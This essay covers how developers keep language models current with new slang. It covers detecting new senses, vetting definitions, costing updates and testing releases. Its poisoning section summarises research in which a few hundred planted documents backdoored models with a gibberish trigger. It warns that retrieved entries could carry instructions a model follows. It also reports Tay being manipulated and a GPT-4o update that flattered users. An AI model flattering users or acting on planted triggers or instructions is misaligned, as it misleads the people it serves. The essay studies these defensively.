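The easiest sign of a new sense to detect is a jump in how often people use the word. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, counted words in podcasts and found that "prompt" became more common after 2022, as people began to talk about prompting chatbots. But a frequency count can't distinguish a new sense from new interest in an old one. In the same podcasts, use of "vaccine" and "mask" surged in 2020 and 2021, when neither word had changed its meaning. A count can also miss a new sense of a word that is already common, such as "ice" for petrol cars, because the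 new use would hardly affect the total.

A more direct method compares contexts. A language model converts each use of the word into a vector that reflects the surrounding sentence, and a program compares the average vector for old text, $\bar{u}$, with the average for new text, $\bar{v}$. If a share $s$ of the new uses have the new sense, and the average vectors for the two senses are $a$ (old) and $b$ (new), then

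$$\bar{v} - \bar{u} = s\,(b - a)$$

When one use in a thousand refers to a car, the average moves by only a thousandth of the distance between the senses, which is too little to notice. Clustering works better, because it groups similar uses from both periods and can find a group that is almost entirely recent. It needs enough examples of the new sense to form a group. A random sample of 2,000 recent uses of "ice" would include only about two that refer to petrol cars, but if a third of the uses on an electric-car forum had the new sense, a sample of 2,000 from that forum would include over 600.

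This works even if the model hasn't learned the new sense, because sentences about chargers and parking differ from sentences about lakes whatever "ice" means. A related method hides the word and has the model predict what fills the gap. If the model predicts "van" and "taxi" in recent sentences but "snow" in older ones, the word has probably gained a sense.

Rare meanings are also hard to find in medical records. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "CCS", which can stand for a heart-disease score or for cubic centimetres. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the mentions refer to the score, so a system has to search through millions of measurements to find them.

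A developer could also reuse NEOTRACE's search for phrases that introduce a word, but without the list of established forms. For example, someone who writes that "ice" is slang for a petrol car has already identified the word and explained its new meaning. In Korean, though, the precision of these phrases ranged from 4 to 73 per cent, so someone would need to check the results.

All the methods that compare contexts also react to changes of topic. A severe winter would produce a new group of sentences about ice on power lines, even if no word had gained a new meaning. So a person or a capable model still has to read a sample from each group.

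### Agreeing on a meaning

Detecting "angel shot" only identifies a string that seems to be new. Patterson and colleagues describe how teams on clinical projects make such a term usable for everyone. They write a "concept sheet" with the exact definition, share it with the whole team, and send out any change at once. Several people also label the same documents independently, and their level of agreement sets a rough upper limit on how well software can do. If two reviewers can't agree whether a sentence uses "ice" for a car, there is little point in counting the model's answer as an error.

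The sheet for "angel shot" should include some sentences that use the code, some that mention it, and some about real drinks. Reviewers should see no more context than the model will. If they can read the whole conversation and the model receives only one sentence, they will set a standard it can't meet.

A correct definition can still do harm if it lacks information about tone. IBM found this when its researchers tried to teach slang to Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Teaching IBM's Watson the meaning of 'OMG'* (Lev-Ram, 2013) reports that the team gave Watson the contents of Urban Dictionary, but Watson could not distinguish polite language from profanity. In one test it answered a researcher with the word "bullshit". The team built a swearing filter and removed the dictionary.

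The case shows that a source of definitions can introduce unwanted language, and that being able to remove the whole source helps. It is weak evidence about current assistants, because Watson was a much older kind of system without their post-training. Lev-Ram also reports that Watson picked up bad habits from Wikipedia, so Urban Dictionary may not have been the only cause. The swearing happened in tests, where a company would want to find it.

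### Why fresh terms are easy to poison

Confirmation also has to guard against people who want the model to learn something false. New terms are vulnerable because they have very few honest uses, whereas a common word has millions, enough to outweigh a few misleading pages. In the Korean collection, words no more than a year old at a model's cutoff appeared in a median of six documents. If the real web had as few documents containing a new phrase, one group of pranksters could, in an afternoon, write most of the text a model learned it from.

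A large training collection offers limited protection against planted documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents planted to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared. A few hundred of these documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of planted documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data.

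Souly and colleagues tested hidden triggers, so their results don't show how many pages it would take to teach a model a false definition. But a trigger works well when it is rare in ordinary text, because the training data then contains few other examples of how to respond to it. A newly coined word is rare in the same way. Ordinary tests are also unlikely to contain the word, so they wouldn't reveal that the model had learned a false definition.

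Requiring several unrelated writers helps here too, provided that the developer counts pages that copy each other as one source. Waiting a few weeks lets honest uses accumulate but lengthens the lag. For a term like "angel shot", where a false definition could put someone in danger, it would be worth asking people who work in bars. Retrieved definitions need the same checks as training text, although a bad one is easier to remove. An entry should also contain nothing that reads as an instruction, because a model may follow instructions in its prompt.

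Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of what happens without such checks. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and users soon got it to post offensive messages. Microsoft's head of research apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

The evidence that Tay learned hatred from its users is mixed, although the bot is often described that way. Neowin, a technology news site, pointed out that some of the worst tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat what they had written. Repeating a sentence on command involves no learning. The case therefore shows that a public bot needs protection from hostile users, but it shows much less about how quickly a model picks up bad language from conversations. Withdrawing a model also includes making sure that nobody can release it again by mistake. According to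 Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter a week later, during testing on 30 March, and it began tweeting about drugs.

### What each kind of update costs

Once a usage has passed these checks, the developer has to decide where to put it, and a rough calculation can help. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and the developer wants to teach it 1,000 usages, each described in a 60-token entry.

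Training takes about $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. For each token, reading takes about $2N$ operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight, and calculating the adjustments to the weights takes about $4N$. The model only reads a prompt, so a prompt takes about $2N$ operations per token. The last column is based on an assumed rate of $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, which is plausible for a modern data-centre GPU.

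| Method | Tokens | Operations | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 6 billion, once | $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ | about a week |
| Fine-tuning on 50 paraphrases of each entry | 3 million, once | $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ | about 5 minutes |
| Whole glossary in the prompt | 60,000 per request | $8.4 \times 10^{14}$ per request | about 2 seconds |
| Three retrieved entries in the prompt | 180 per request | $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ per request | about 6 milliseconds |

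Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of a prompt grows with every request. The two are equal after $R$ requests, where

$$R = \frac{6N D_{\text{training}}}{2N D_{\text{prompt}}} = \frac{3\,D_{\text{training}}}{D_{\text{prompt}}}$$

The size of the model cancels out, so these break-even points would be the same for a much larger one:

| | Against the whole glossary | Against three retrieved entries |
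|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 150 requests | 50,000 requests |
| Continued pretraining | 300,000 requests | 100 million requests |

A service with a million requests a day would recover the cost of fine-tuning in a little over an hour by avoiding retrieval. Recovering the cost of continued pretraining would take 100 days, by which time the developer would probably want to update the model again. But the model also learns news and much else from the 6 billion tokens used in continued pretraining, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole cost to learning 1,000 words.

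The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Caching lets a service process a fixed glossary once and reuse most of the result, which would raise the 150 requests considerably.
- Attention costs more as a prompt gets longer. In a typical model of this size, it would roughly double the cost of reading the whole glossary.
- Somebody has to write the training examples. If a model of the same size generated the 3 million tokens, that would add about a third to the cost of fine-tuning.
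- Fine-tuning may need several passes through the examples, some replayed text, and better examples than paraphrases, which taught little in the experiments of Park and colleagues.
- Retrieval needs a database and a search for each request.

People's time matters more than any of these. If an editor spends ten minutes checking each usage, the whole list takes 167 hours, while the fine-tuning takes five minutes of computation. Testing adds more time. Three of the four methods need the same editorial work on individual words. The fourth, continued pretraining, uses the new text without this checking.

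Fine-tuning and retrieval both cost so little to run that it makes more sense to choose between them by how well they work and how easily the developer can undo them. "Angel shot" could go into the retrieval database as soon as the editors agree on it, and into the examples for a later training run if the phrase lasts. "Ice" belongs on the short list of words that the software always looks up, because the model may not search for it otherwise.

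### Testing, releasing and withdrawing

A test for the new entry should cover the tasks described earlier for "angel shot" and the side effects of whichever method the developer chose. General tests won't cover these. If one conversation in 100,000 mentions the phrase, a trial release covering 50,000 conversations would probably contain no mention of it. The developer therefore has to write the cases, and needs a fair number of them, because a model that handles 300 varied examples without a mistake could still have a true error rate of about 1 per cent.

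An update can pass a full set of tests and still fail, as OpenAI found in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, encourage their anger and support impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check.

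The automatic tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured flattery, and the company decided to trust the numbers. The update then went as follows:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
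| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI's experience with an update that made its model flatter people shows that separate improvements can interact, that a favourable trial with users can be misleading, and that a company needs a working copy of the previous version. It also suggests changing the prompt first and then restoring the old weights, since the prompt change took effect sooner. The case isn't evidence that newer language makes a model flatter people, because it didn't involve new words, fresher data was only one of several changes, and OpenAI gives a much more specific account of how user ratings could have caused the flattery.

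Keeping vocabulary changes separate also makes it easier to undo a single mistake. If a developer trains 1,000 usages into the weights at once and one turns out to be dangerously wrong, going back to the previous version also removes the other 999. If the model retrieves usages from a database instead, the developer can delete just the wrong entry.

Entries also need review after a successful release. If "angel shot" became too well known to work as a discreet call for help, bars might adopt another phrase, and an assistant that still recommended the old one would be giving bad advice. The database should record when somebody last confirmed each entry, and terms that affect safety should be reviewed more often.

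### How often models change

Developers now release models so often that a fine-tuned vocabulary may not stay in use for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and began releasing GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, according to its *ChatGPT Release Notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for 18 November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

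Counts of model releases across the industry depend on which models are included. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted the main text and reasoning models from seven large developers and found 12 releases in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 rate is roughly one release every eight days, or one every eight weeks per developer. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, which includes small models, lists 59 releases in September 2026 and 34 in October. Its figures are only a rough guide, because the page gives a monthly average of about 11 while its own table implies about 26.

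It isn't clear that the pace is still increasing. The investor Tunguz, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis, found no upward trend after November 2025 and estimated that large improvements in the best models typically come about three and a half months apart. The increase Segreto reported is mostly between 2025 and 2026, so they could both be right.

Frequent releases don't guarantee that a model's training data includes recent language. The five proprietary models from 2026 that Kim and colleagues tested came out four to seven months after their training cutoffs.

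Many customers switch models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models have a half-life of six weeks in data from the hosting company Vercel, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers probably switch faster than most companies. A company that switches has to repeat its fine-tuning on each new model and test the result. A service would need about 1,200 requests a day to reach, within six weeks, the 50,000 at which fine-tuning becomes cheaper than retrieval. A glossary can move to the new model unchanged, though it also needs testing there.

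Some developers also change a model between releases. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, each with new post-training, so the weights changed while the name stayed the same. The practice seems to have continued. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* describes an update to GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, and a copy of OpenAI's notes posted by tech234a1 describes a similar one to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May. Both updates concerned style and quality, and neither announcement mentions newer vocabulary. Some changes involve no training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company changed GPT-5.2 Instant's personality through the system prompt in January 2026.

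Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has the fastest documented update cycle. It says it can produce a new version of its Composer model every five hours by training on real use. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company collects users' interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the result for new faults and deploys it. The rewards are based on signs such as whether a programmer kept a suggested edit or sent an annoyed reply.

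A company can update a live model several times a day. Teaching it idioms from users' reactions would be harder than teaching it to code that way. A programmer soon notices when code doesn't work, but someone who has to ask what an angel shot is can't correct a wrong answer. The system would also need protection against people who coordinate to teach it nonsense.

### When people learn words from the model

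Frequent updates are meant to help models follow changes in how people use language, but Yakura and colleagues provide good evidence that models also influence how people use it. They studied words that ChatGPT used much more than human writers did, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". To exclude text that a chatbot had written, they used 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted conversation.

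Researchers estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had changed in the same way before its release in November 2022. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the increase was statistically convincing for only 13.

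Use of "delve" then fell. By early 2026 it was 15 per cent below the estimate in those podcasts and 35 per cent below in a general sample of podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models had also stopped overusing it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed more common.

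The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people, because podcasts can't prove that any individual speaker picked up a word from a chatbot. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

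Each person saw a randomly chosen synonym, so the chatbot must have caused the difference. But three minutes is a short time, and everyone already knew both words, so the experiment doesn't show that people would adopt an unfamiliar idiom or still prefer "mug" a month later.

Some of what people say and write becomes training text, which completes a loop. Suppose a model uses a word $g$ times as often as its training text does, and a share $s$ of new text follows the model's habits. If $x_0$ is how often people would use the word without any influence, its frequency in the next round of text is

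$$x_{t+1} = (1-s)\,x_0 + s\,g\,x_t$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $g = 5$, the word settles at 1.8 times its natural frequency. If $sg$ is 1 or more, its frequency keeps growing until somebody intervenes. This calculation exaggerates the danger, because each new model also learns from old text, and people and developers intervene, as they did with "delve". More frequent updates mean more rounds of the loop each year, but also more chances to correct overuse.

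Yakura and colleagues conclude that developers can no longer treat human language as an independent check on what models produce. A rise in a word's frequency is therefore harder to interpret, since people may only be picking up words that recent chatbots overused. A developer could compare new words with those its own model overuses and give more weight to unscripted speech, though the podcasts show that chatbots influence even speech.

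The findings also bear on value lock in the words for groups of people. The experiment supports the claim that people absorb a model's wording, at least for ordinary synonyms. The history of "delve" suggests the opposite, because speakers dropped the word after they came to associate it with chatbots. People who care about the name of their own group would probably resist a model's wording at least as strongly. An assistant that used a slang term too often might help put it out of fashion in the same way.
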